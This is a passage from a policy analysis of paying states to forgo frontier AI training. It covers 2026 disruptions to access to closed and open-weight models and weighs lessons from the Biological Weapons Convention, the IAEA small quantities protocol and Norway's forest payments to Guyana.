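Forgone value is negative when AI progress adds less than about 0.23 per cent a year to output, so the state should need no payment. Most governments behave as if they were in this position, though some may be unable to raise the money or may expect to fail. In the middle column, the state would want at least $2.4 billion a year, more than the $1 billion in the original example, mainly because that example left out the risk to supply. In the last column, which is closest to Leicht's view of the future, the price is $18 billion a year even though the gap is still only five months.

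In the bottom row, the state's own models would be worse than the free ones in ordinary years, so the programme would be worth having only as insurance. Its insurance value alone could justify the programme if AI added 3 per cent a year to output. This assumes that the state could stay nine months behind after other developers stopped publishing, which Leicht would dispute.

A dependable supply of closed models would change the result more than any of these assumptions. A state that could always buy the best models would lose no capability by not training and would need no insurance, so its forgone value would be minus $1.5 billion in all three columns. A payer that runs closed models could therefore buy restraint very cheaply by guaranteeing access, if the recipient believed the guarantee. Such a guarantee became harder to believe in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic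 to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

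## Events of 2026 that tested access to closed and open models

A state that gives up frontier training can keep up by using closed models that a payer promises to supply, or whatever open-weight models developers continue to publish. In June 2026 the American government interrupted the supply of closed models. Over the following months, the American and Chinese governments each considered restricting open ones.

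### Eighteen days without the best closed models

Foreign governments were already worried about access that spring. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The White House blocked its proposal to raise the number to 120, according to ORF Middle East. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. In May, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on getting every frontier model early.

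On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 for cyber security specialists and Fable 5 for the general public. Three days later it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Press reports traced the letter to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

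A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. Hogue-Spears writes in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the controls lasted 18 days.

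The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that a week after the controls ended, only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos 5, so foreign cyber defenders were still waiting. Most OpenAI customers also had to wait, because the government asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first. Those partners got it on 26 June, and everyone else got it on 9 July.

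The letter surprised lawyers because the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions saying so, and to a bill in Congress that would grant the power the department had just used. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A state that accepts access in return for forgoing frontier training therefore needs a binding commitment from the government that can overrule the developer, as well as a contract with the developer.

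France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report that buying through a large cloud company gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so every platform lost the models at once. James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank, writes that European and Asian customers now look for less erratic suppliers, and that open models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use.

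Lewis gives no sales figures, and the move to open models had begun well before June. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models' share of the text handled there rose from under 2 per cent in October 2024 to over 45 per cent in April 2026. Price probably explains most of the rise.

### How much the interruption can show

The episode is a poor test of what a short lead is worth. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, and the letter did not cover older models, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the new models into their work stopped mid-task. But much of that disruption came from having to switch without notice, which would cause problems even if the replacement were just as good.

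The period was also very short, at 18 days. In the middle column of the rich state's balance sheet, each month behind the frontier costs $1 billion a year, so falling back five months for 18 days would cost the state about $0.25 billion. A lead could therefore be worth a lot over several years and still have almost no visible effect in under three weeks.

The case is better evidence about reliability, though a single event can show only that a cutoff is possible, not how often to expect one. The balance sheet gives an idea of how much unreliability a recipient could accept. With perfectly dependable access to closed models, the state's forgone value was minus $1.5 billion a year. With no such access, it was $2.4 billion if AI progress adds 0.6 per cent a year to output, and $18 billion if it adds 3 per cent. If the state used open-weight models whenever the payer cut it off, it would break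 even at about 20 weeks a year without access under the 0.6 per cent assumption, but at only four weeks under the 3 per cent assumption.

On those invented figures, a repeat of June every year would not ruin access as a form of payment, even for a state whose economy depended heavily on AI, but a cutoff lasting several months would. Averages make the payer's offer look better than it is, however, because a government is most likely to lose access during a quarrel with the payer or a security scare, when it may need the models most.

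When a state receives model access in return for forgoing frontier training, the threat of losing that access within a day is a good deterrent against secret training, but only if honest recipients expect to keep theirs. A state that may be cut off even if it keeps its promise has less reason to do so. In June, the users who lost access had done nothing to provoke the letter, and allies fared no better than anyone else.

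Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that what happened in June was an aberration, since access returned within weeks and American companies want foreign revenue. They reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. The delay to GPT-5.6 partly supports this, although a White House official insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission.

Their closest parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, and Europe did so despite its alliance with Washington. If states don't believe a payer's promise of access, they could likewise start the training programmes the payer wanted to prevent.

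### Permission to buy as payment

The United Arab Emirates made a roughly similar exchange when it accepted American conditions in return for chips, though it did not agree to forgo frontier training. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, has followed the same template, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

The United States mainly gave permission to buy. Granting permission costs a payer little or nothing and brings its companies revenue, yet at least two rich states thought it worth real concessions. This suggests that buying restraint might take much less cash than the value the recipient forgoes. It does not show how much a state would need to be paid for restraint in training, because the Emirates kept the right to train their own models. The United States would presumably have had to offer more for them to give up that right.

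Permission can also change. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, so a state paid in chips could not freely sell computing time to Chinese customers.

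A licence requirement is not a ban, and chips already delivered keep working. Delivered hardware is therefore safer for the recipient than access to a model, but riskier for the payer, who can't switch it off if the recipient breaks the agreement.

### Who publishes the free substitute

The best-known publishers of strong open-weight models are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains why they release their models for free. Doing so attracts attention, investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve large numbers of customers while training the next model, so they lose less business than an American company would by letting others run their models.

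These motives are commercial, and they could change if the developers got more chips or needed more revenue. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai already keep some of their models closed.

Running an open-weight substitute also takes expensive hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. A state that has downloaded the weights but has no suitable data centre depends on a hosting company, which a government can order to stop hosting the model.

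### Restrictions proposed in Washington

In July 2026, reports that the American government might restrict Chinese open-weight models divided the American industry. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking them to regulate dangerous capabilities and uses instead of publication. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement by technology companies, appeared two days later. It accepts that open weights carry real risks, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

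The leading developers of closed models did not sign at first, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two of them were lobbying for the opposite position that week. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Meanwhile, American officials were threatening to sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called such accusations groundless on 27 July, in a statement translated by Sinocism (2026).

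In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

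Rules for American companies would not delete any files in other countries, but a payer could write the same restriction into its payment terms. Suppose the rich state accepted American chips on condition that it avoided Chinese technology, including models. It would then have to rely on Amazon's open-weight model, which is about three months behind the best Chinese one. At $1 billion a month, the condition would add $3 billion to the state's forgone value and so raise the price of the restraint the payer was trying to buy.

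Chip controls may have a similar effect. The November rule also closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies can use. If Washington trades access for concessions, the American advantage would fall to three to five times by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the advantage would be five to 17 times, depending on how many chips China can make for itself.

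Nobody can convert those ratios directly into months of lag. But if strict controls slow the main publishers of open-weight models, every state that relies on those models falls further behind. This suggests, though it is only an inference, that a payer may have to choose between strict controls on China and cheap agreements with other states to forgo frontier training.

### Licences for open releases in Beijing

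China's government could stop its developers from publishing weights, and in 2026 it began developing ways to do so selectively. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and no public or foreign release for the most sensitive models. In June and early July, the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the limits could cover both open and closed models but might apply only to future ones, according to The Straits Times.

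President Xi Jinping then called for openness in a speech on 17 July, and some observers concluded that the matter was settled. Because the speech also stressed security and control, Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them with openness. He doubts that fear of domestic dissent would lead to a crackdown, since the state already watches online communication closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to cause one.

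On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves, which is close to the trigger Webster describes. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state calls "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data".

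The draft is mild on ordinary open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, and it promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster described the licensing as automatic and said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed their registration. Releases have continued, with Moonshot publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But registering and licensing releases makes it easier for the government to refuse one later.

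The draft exempts the use of Chinese models through websites and apps but controls the transfer of the models themselves. The American letter of June instead stopped people from using models that never left Anthropic's machines. A state that uses American services and keeps Chinese weights as a fallback is therefore exposed to different decisions by two governments. If each government had a 10 per cent chance of cutting off its supply in a given year, and the decisions were independent, the state would lose both in only one year in a hundred.

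An agreement between the United States and China would undermine that independence, because the two governments could restrict both supplies together. They are still far from such a deal, but in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

### How an agreement changes the gap

This matters because the gap can change after the recipient signs, and the deal itself may change it. The table covers the rich state's first year after signing, starting from a gap of five months. It uses the invented prices from the original example, in which the state's own model would have been three months behind the frontier.

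| What happens in the year after signing (illustrative, $ billion) | Gap in months | Recipient's forgone value | Payer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models advance at the same pace | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Open-weight models advance at half the pace | 11 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Open-weight releases stop | 17 | 13 | 21 | 5 |
| The closed frontier halts and open-weight models catch up | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

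If open releases stop, the recipient's cost rises from $1 billion to $13 billion, and a payment that looked generous at signing would cover only a fraction of the loss. This payer's gain rises by even more, so the deal as a whole becomes more valuable and the payer could afford to make up the difference. It might not do so, because by then the recipient's threat to resume training would carry less weight. Contract terms that tie the payment to the gap between closed and open models could address this.

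These figures assume the state could have stayed three months behind without open releases to learn from. If its own programme would also have fallen further behind, both its loss and the payer's gain would be smaller.

A recipient that sees the danger will ask for more at the start. If it expects a 30 per cent chance that open releases will stop soon after it signs, its expected forgone value rises from $1 billion to $4.6 billion. The payer's expected gain rises from $3 billion to $8.4 billion, and the expected surplus goes from a loss of $1 billion to a gain of $0.8 billion. Uncertainty about open releases can therefore justify a deal that would not be worth signing if the gap were sure to stay at five months. But it makes the deal worse for a payer that mainly fears the race itself.

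The order in which states sign also matters. The main publishers of strong open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement in which China gave up frontier training would probably slow or end the supply to everyone else. If a payer signed up smaller states first, at low prices, and China afterwards, forgoing training would hurt the smaller states more than it did when they agreed to the price. They therefore have good reason to ask about China before they sign. No such agreement exists, so this is an inference from who publishes the models.

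In the table's last row, the leading closed developers stop and the open ones continue until they catch up. The recipient then loses nothing by abstaining, and the payer no longer benefits from the recipient having a weaker model. The row assumes that everyone stops at the frozen frontier, but open developers outside the agreement could go past it. In Gan's example, catching a leader that has stopped takes twelve months, so a halt that left out the main open-weight developers might preserve the leaders' position for only about a year. Rhodium Group describes a similar worry among American supporters of strict controls, who argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China does too.

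If closed developers halt and open developers don't, access to closed models soon loses its value as payment, because anyone can download an open model that is as good. If open releases stop while the closed frontier advances, access becomes more valuable every month and costs the payer little more to provide. A payer with closed models could then use access to cover most of the recipient's $13 billion loss, but the recipient would have no up-to-date alternative and would depend entirely on the kind of access that disappeared in June.

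## Historical agreements in which restraint came cheap

If open-weight releases stopped, the rich state would soon have to give up much more to keep its promise, and it would be more tempted to cheat. Governments have made other promises that required little sacrifice at the time, and some are old enough that we know what happened next. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to a ban on biological weapons that included no inspections. From 1974 the IAEA excused states with little nuclear material from most of its checks. From 2009 Norway paid Guyana to keep forest loss low, although Guyana was already losing very little forest.

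### Renouncing biological weapons

In 1969 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes. Summaries of declassified documents in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* suggest that chemical weapons mattered more to officials. At one meeting they discussed how to define an adequate ability to retaliate with chemical weapons, and the National Security Council meeting that considered the finished review also focused on chemical weapons. The biological programme seems to have had few defenders at that level, though this is an inference.

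On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, and he asked for nothing in return. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A review had also found that they gave the country no compelling military advantage. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger ordered a committee of American officials to review the remaining research every year, but foreign inspectors had no right to see it.

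Historians differ on how much the United States gave up. Wright describes Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons as partly a compromise, in which the United States gave up the weapons of least military use and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is more sceptical of the official reasoning. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners may have feared that poorer enemies would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. On this account, Nixon wanted other countries to believe the weapons were not worth having.

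Both accounts could be right, because the United States had a substitute in its thousands of nuclear warheads. It lost little by giving up another means of mass killing, however deadly, while a country without nuclear weapons would have given up far more by making the same promise. Similarly, a state with good open-weight models loses little by not training its own.

Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 they accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, provided that it had no verification provisions. Britain and the United States agreed to drop those provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The nearest thing to a payment was the treaty's protection, as described by the Nuclear Threat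 Initiative, of members' right to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* calls this remedy ineffective. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

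### Why nobody inspected the laboratories

The immediate reason the parties skipped inspections was that the Soviet Union refused them, and it would probably have refused them whatever the weapons were worth. In May 1972 the two superpowers limited their long-range missiles, the weapons they valued most, and those agreements had no on-site inspections either, because each side relied on its own satellites. The lack of inspections is therefore weak evidence that the parties thought the weapons were nearly worthless.

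Missile limits could be verified by counting silos in satellite images, but this method couldn't work for biological weapons because an image doesn't show whether a fermentation tank holds a vaccine or a weapon. Even inspectors on site would have had trouble telling, because the same equipment and many of the same organisms have legitimate uses.

Low perceived value better explains why Britain and the United States signed anyway. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, so a treaty without inspections required no further sacrifice, and any restraint it produced in other countries was a gain. If the United States had still valued its biological arsenal, it would presumably have demanded proof that the Soviet Union was giving up its own. Governments did hold out for inspections before banning chemical weapons in 1993. The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War had ended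 by then and the Soviet objection to inspections had disappeared.

Events after the Soviet programme came to light also count against the weapons' low value as the main obstacle. Governments knew by then that at least one major power had valued the weapons highly, and they spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose American defence and commercial secrets. This failure fits well with Coe and Vaynman's general argument that arms control monitoring can reveal too much to be acceptable.

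Finke gives a different reason why states accept inspections. He suggests that NPT members agreed to an unprecedented degree of international control because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If so, states' support for inspections depends on how much harm they fear as well as on how much they give up. A state that gives up little could therefore still want strict checks if it fears great harm, like a payer with a large B0.

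The convention also did very little to deter cheating. It offered no payment that a cheating state could lose, and the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council penalty. In the inspection model, only near-certain detection deters a state with so little to lose, even if the gain from cheating is tiny.

Soviet behaviour shows how hard it is to estimate another state's gain from cheating. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so by the American reasoning a biological programme should have added little to its power, yet it spent heavily on one for two decades. With AI, a payer could underestimate that gain if it assumed that the recipient's military valued a secret model no more than the payer would in its position.

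Biological weapons differ from AI most in how hard they are to detect. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. A government would therefore have less excuse for leaving inspections out of an AI agreement than the negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had. Another difference is that nobody paid the United States to renounce biological weapons in 1969, so its decision shows only that a state may give up a weapon for its own reasons.

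### Excusing states with little to inspect

Many of the states that accept IAEA safeguards under the NPT have no reactors and hardly any nuclear material. In 1974 the agency introduced a standard *small quantities protocol* for these states. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), a state qualified if it had little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures while the state met those conditions.

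The arrangement looked sensible because these states were giving up something they had no near prospect of building. Inspectors would have travelled a long way without finding anything, and small governments would have had to file detailed reports with nothing to declare. In terms of the surplus formula, the IAEA cut the cost of verification almost to zero because the gain from cheating also seemed close to zero.

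*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) identifies the flaw in the protocol, which suspended both the initial report in which a state lists its nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked that report. The IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified for the exemption, and granted one unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

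By 2005, 76 states had protocols in force and another 12 had signed them, according to the IAEA (2005). In June of that year the agency's board accepted that the protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system, and in September it made three changes:

- A state can no longer have a protocol if it has a nuclear facility or plans to build one.
- A state with a protocol must report all its nuclear material and give early notice of the design of any new facility.
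- The IAEA has the right to inspect.

The revision still spares small states much work, for instance by letting them combine their reports on nuclear material into a single annual one.

No scandal forced the 2005 revision. Mayhew (2023) calls it proactive and contrasts it with the *Additional Protocol* of 1997, which gave inspectors wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, called the revision "timely and necessary".

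Revising the standard text did not change existing agreements, because each state had to consent to the new version. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 86 states had the revised text in June 2025 and 13 still had the original. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those 13 are keeping their commitments. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still urged the remaining states to update their protocols in June 2026, more than 20 years after the board's decision.

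Lenient terms can therefore be hard to tighten, even when the inspecting agency and most members want to. A payer that exempts recipient states from checks while open-weight models are close to the frontier would likely face the same difficulty if the gap grows, unless the agreement includes an end date for the exemption.

### Saudi Arabia outgrows its exemption

Saudi Arabia is an example of why the original protocol worried people. Ahmad (2024) notes that the country was still on it despite several years of significant nuclear development. Saudi Arabia also planned to eventually enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. VOA reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said for years that his country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

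None of this ended the exemption. According to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*, a small research reactor in Riyadh was nearly complete, and the protocol would have lapsed only when the operators put nuclear material into the reactor. So a state could train its engineers, choose its sites and build its first reactor under rules meant for states with no nuclear industry.

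The Saudi energy minister announced in 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol, and in July 2024 the kingdom asked the IAEA to end it. The IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024) records that the protocol ended on 31 December 2024, over 19 years after the board had changed the rules. The kingdom became subject to ordinary safeguards even though no one had shown that it had broken a promise.

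In July 2026 the American and Saudi energy ministers signed an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation and another on safeguards, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). Neither requires Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that the deal's extra inspections apply only to sites where the two countries work together. They would not cover uranium mines or let inspectors follow up evidence of secret work at undeclared sites. The deal could also let Saudi Arabia obtain American enrichment technology.

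The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, disagrees about the inspections. *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reported his view on 18 November, when Congress had not yet approved the deal. Grossi's judgment matters because his agency would do the inspecting, but good access to declared sites does not answer the objection about undeclared ones.

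The American position also suggests that a payer's interests can weaken verification. The Trump administration expects the deal to revive the American nuclear industry, so it has a commercial reason to accept terms that previous administrations resisted. A government that rewarded AI restraint by letting other states buy its companies' chips would presumably have a similar reason to accept weaker verification.

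### Matching inspections to the time a state would need

For some states, the IAEA now decides how much to inspect by estimating how long each route to a bomb would take. It classes a route as near term if the state could complete it within two years, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if longer. Shorter routes get more frequent and intensive checks, as do routes that involve more sensitive material. By mid-2025 the agency had drawn up or updated inspection plans of this kind for 45 states, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol and had good records. For almost all of these states, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

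An AI agreement could borrow this approach. A recipient with a few hundred chips might file an annual report, while one with a large data centre would receive regular visits. The checks would tighten as a recipient came closer to being able to train a frontier model, without any need to renegotiate the agreement. The old protocol's history suggests, though this is an inference, that every recipient should declare its chips at the start and that the lighter treatment should end when a state decides to build a large data centre rather than when it begins training.

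The nuclear schedule would be far too slow for AI, however. A state might need years to build an enrichment plant, but Leicht estimates 18 to 24 months for a large data centre, and a state that already has one could start training almost immediately. A state could also rent chips in another country. States under the small quantities protocol have no free substitute for enriched uranium comparable to open-weight models, so the value of a secret nuclear programme does not depend on what foreign companies release or when.

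### Paying Guyana for forest it was already keeping

Norway and Guyana signed a climate and forest partnership in November 2009. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) describes it as a five-year agreement worth $250 million. REDD+ refers to international schemes that reward developing countries for protecting forests. According to the Center for Global Development, Norway would pay $5 for each ton of greenhouse gas emissions that Guyana avoided.

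Nobody can observe avoided emissions directly, so the two governments had to choose a *reference level*, a rate of forest loss that represented what would have happened without the deal, and count any lower rate as an achievement. They first set it at 0.45 per cent of the forest a year. Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm* explains that they based this figure on the studies then available from Guyana and on average rates in other countries.

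A consultancy, Pöyry, then examined satellite images and other data and found that Guyana had been losing only 0.02 per cent a year.

| Annual forest loss | Per cent of forest |
|---|---|
| Guyana's average, 1990 to 2009 | 0.02 |
| Actual loss in 2010 | 0.056 |
| Level at which payment stops under the 2011 rules | 0.1 |
| Reference level from 2011 | 0.275 |
| First reference level, 2009 | 0.45 |

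The first reference level for Norway's payments to Guyana was more than 22 times the historical rate of deforestation, so even though forest loss nearly tripled in 2010, it still counted as a large reduction. In March 2011, the Guyanese newspaper Kaieteur News quoted a critic, Furones, who said that Guyana had an incentive to profit from more forestry while Norway paid it for less deforestation.

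That spring, the governments lowered the reference level to 0.275 per cent, still almost 14 times the historical rate. Kaieteur News (2011) quoted their admission that under this level alone, Guyana could earn significant payments while forest loss increased. They therefore added a stricter rule that reduces payments if forest loss exceeds the 2010 level of 0.056 per cent, according to NICFI, Norway's climate and forest initiative. "At 0.1 [percent of deforestation]… nothing is due to Guyana," Norway's environment minister, Erik Solheim, said in Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011).

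This rule changed the incentive more than the lower reference level did. If a full year's payment were $40 million and fell in a straight line between the two limits (illustrative figures), every extra hundredth of a percentage point of forest loss would cost Guyana about $9 million. The payment was still generous for what Guyana had been doing anyway, but it gave the government a strong reason not to let forest loss rise much.

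There is also a reasonable case for a high reference level. If Norway had used the historical deforestation rate, a country that had looked after its forest would have earned almost nothing, while a country that had been destroying its forest could have earned a lot by slowing down. The same problem arises with AI, because a state that has never trained a frontier model has a historical rate of zero. A payer that rewards only reductions could not pay that state until it had started training.

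### Did the money save any forest?

Estimates of what Norway paid vary. The Center for Global Development puts the total at about $125 million by 2016, much of it held back for a hydroelectric project. Winrock's *Saving the Forests* reports nearly $200 million by the end of the five-year agreement in 2015, and NICFI reports about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner in all. These sources may be counting different things, since money could stay in a fund for years before anyone in Guyana spent it. The Government of Guyana's *Explanatory Note* says that some payments did not depend on forest loss.

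The best evidence that the agreement reduced forest loss is a preliminary analysis by Anand Roopsind and colleagues. It found that Guyana lost over 30 per cent less forest from 2010 to 2015 than they estimated it would have lost without the agreement. Kaieteur News (2019) reports that this avoided about 12.8 million tons of carbon dioxide. Roopsind credited both the payments and better forest management, but cautioned that trade had probably shifted some of the forest loss to other countries.

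This finding is compatible with the rise in forest loss since 2009. Gold mining causes most of Guyana's deforestation, and the price of gold rose from under $1,000 an ounce in 2009 to over $1,600 in 2012. Without the agreement, miners might have cleared much more forest. A payer that only compares a recipient's current and past behavior could therefore mistake real restraint for failure, as well as inactivity for restraint.

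Timothy Laing, an economist who has studied the scheme, doubts the result. He points out in Mongabay's article that it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. Newer techniques let miners extract more gold while clearing less forest, so a high gold price may have caused less damage than the model assumes. He also asks why the scheme would have reduced forest loss when little of the money was spent in Guyana during those years. Hook and Laing (2021), in *Critical reflections on ten years of the Guyana-Norway REDD+ agreement*, conclude that aid projects with many conditions do little against rising deforestation.

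Laing's point about unspent money is weaker than it looks, because a government can change its behaviour to earn money it expects to spend later, and under the 2011 rules Guyana stood to lose that money if forest loss increased. His objection to the comparison is harder to answer, because we can't observe what Guyana would have done without the deal. The Norwegian official Andreas Tveteraas told Winrock that Guyana had kept deforestation very low, but the rate was also low before the deal.

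Even on the favourable estimate, Norway paid for much more restraint than it caused. At $5 a ton, 12.8 million tons would have cost $64 million. If Norway paid $200 million, only about a third of the money bought additional restraint at the agreed price, and each extra ton cost nearly $16. The calculation is rough because some payments had other purposes and some of the forest loss may have moved elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a payment can be worthwhile even when much of the restraint would have happened anyway, since Norway might reasonably have accepted $16 a ton if it had known the price.

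Forest loss in Guyana reportedly rose sharply once the payments stopped, though the government disputes this. If it did, the rise is evidence that the payments had reduced forest loss, but only while they lasted. AI payments might have the same limit, since a state that abstained for five years could keep its data centres and begin training when the payments ended.

Forests differ from AI models in ways that mostly made Norway's task easier. Satellites can measure forest loss every year, while a secret training run leaves far less public evidence. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so Norway gained something from every ton avoided. A state paying for AI restraint might gain almost nothing from stopping a programme that would have failed. Leakage could also occur in AI if the chips and researchers that a recipient does not use go to a leading developer, in which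 case the payment would help speed up the race it was meant to slow.

### Whether the promises lasted

| Agreement | Did restraint hold? | Did breaking the promise become more valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No, the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale | Probably, as genetic engineering made new weapons possible |
| Small quantities protocol | Apparently, but inspectors had little right to look | Yes for Saudi Arabia, as its nuclear plans grew |
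| Norway and Guyana | Partly: forest loss rose from a very low base but stayed low | Yes, as the price of gold rose |

Of the agreements that seemed to require little sacrifice, only the ban on biological weapons failed outright. The Soviet Union broke it almost at once by keeping up its weapons program. It valued the weapons more than its partners had supposed, and the techniques for moving genes between organisms that scientists developed in the early 1970s gave it further reason to continue.

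The small quantities protocol's clean record is weak evidence that it worked. No state that held one has built a nuclear weapon, but most of those states could not have built one under any rules. The protocol's original text also prevented the IAEA from finding smaller violations. Paying states to forgo frontier AI training when they had no prospect of doing it would probably produce a similar record, which would be just as uninformative.

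The value of a violation changed in all three cases, but the parties adjusted their terms at very different speeds. Norway and Guyana tightened theirs within about a year and a half. The IAEA took 31 years to revise its protocol, and some states still haven't accepted the new text. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on inspections. Norway paid each year for results, so it could withhold the next instalment. That leverage may explain the difference in speed, though a deal between two friendly governments is also easier to amend than a treaty with a hundred members. Anyone paying states to forgo AI training would have the same leverage if they paid in yearly instalments.

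Three cases are too few to show how often restraint fails when states give up little by agreeing to it, and these three are well known because something went wrong or people argued about the results. Agreements that everyone keeps attract less attention. A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons from the seabed, where neither superpower had put any, and no violation has come to light in more than 50 years. Saudi Arabia was an exception even among the states with small quantities protocols, since most of the others still have no nuclear industry to inspect.

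## Draft AI agreements and how they would pay and verify

The gap between open-weight and closed models could widen within months, so the terms of an AI agreement would need to change even faster than those of the Norway-Guyana agreement. The main proposals describe inspections in more detail than payments, and several assume that most states are years behind.

### What states would give up and receive

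The strictest draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. States would give up any training run above 10²⁴ operations and could add no more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would also restrict research into better training methods.

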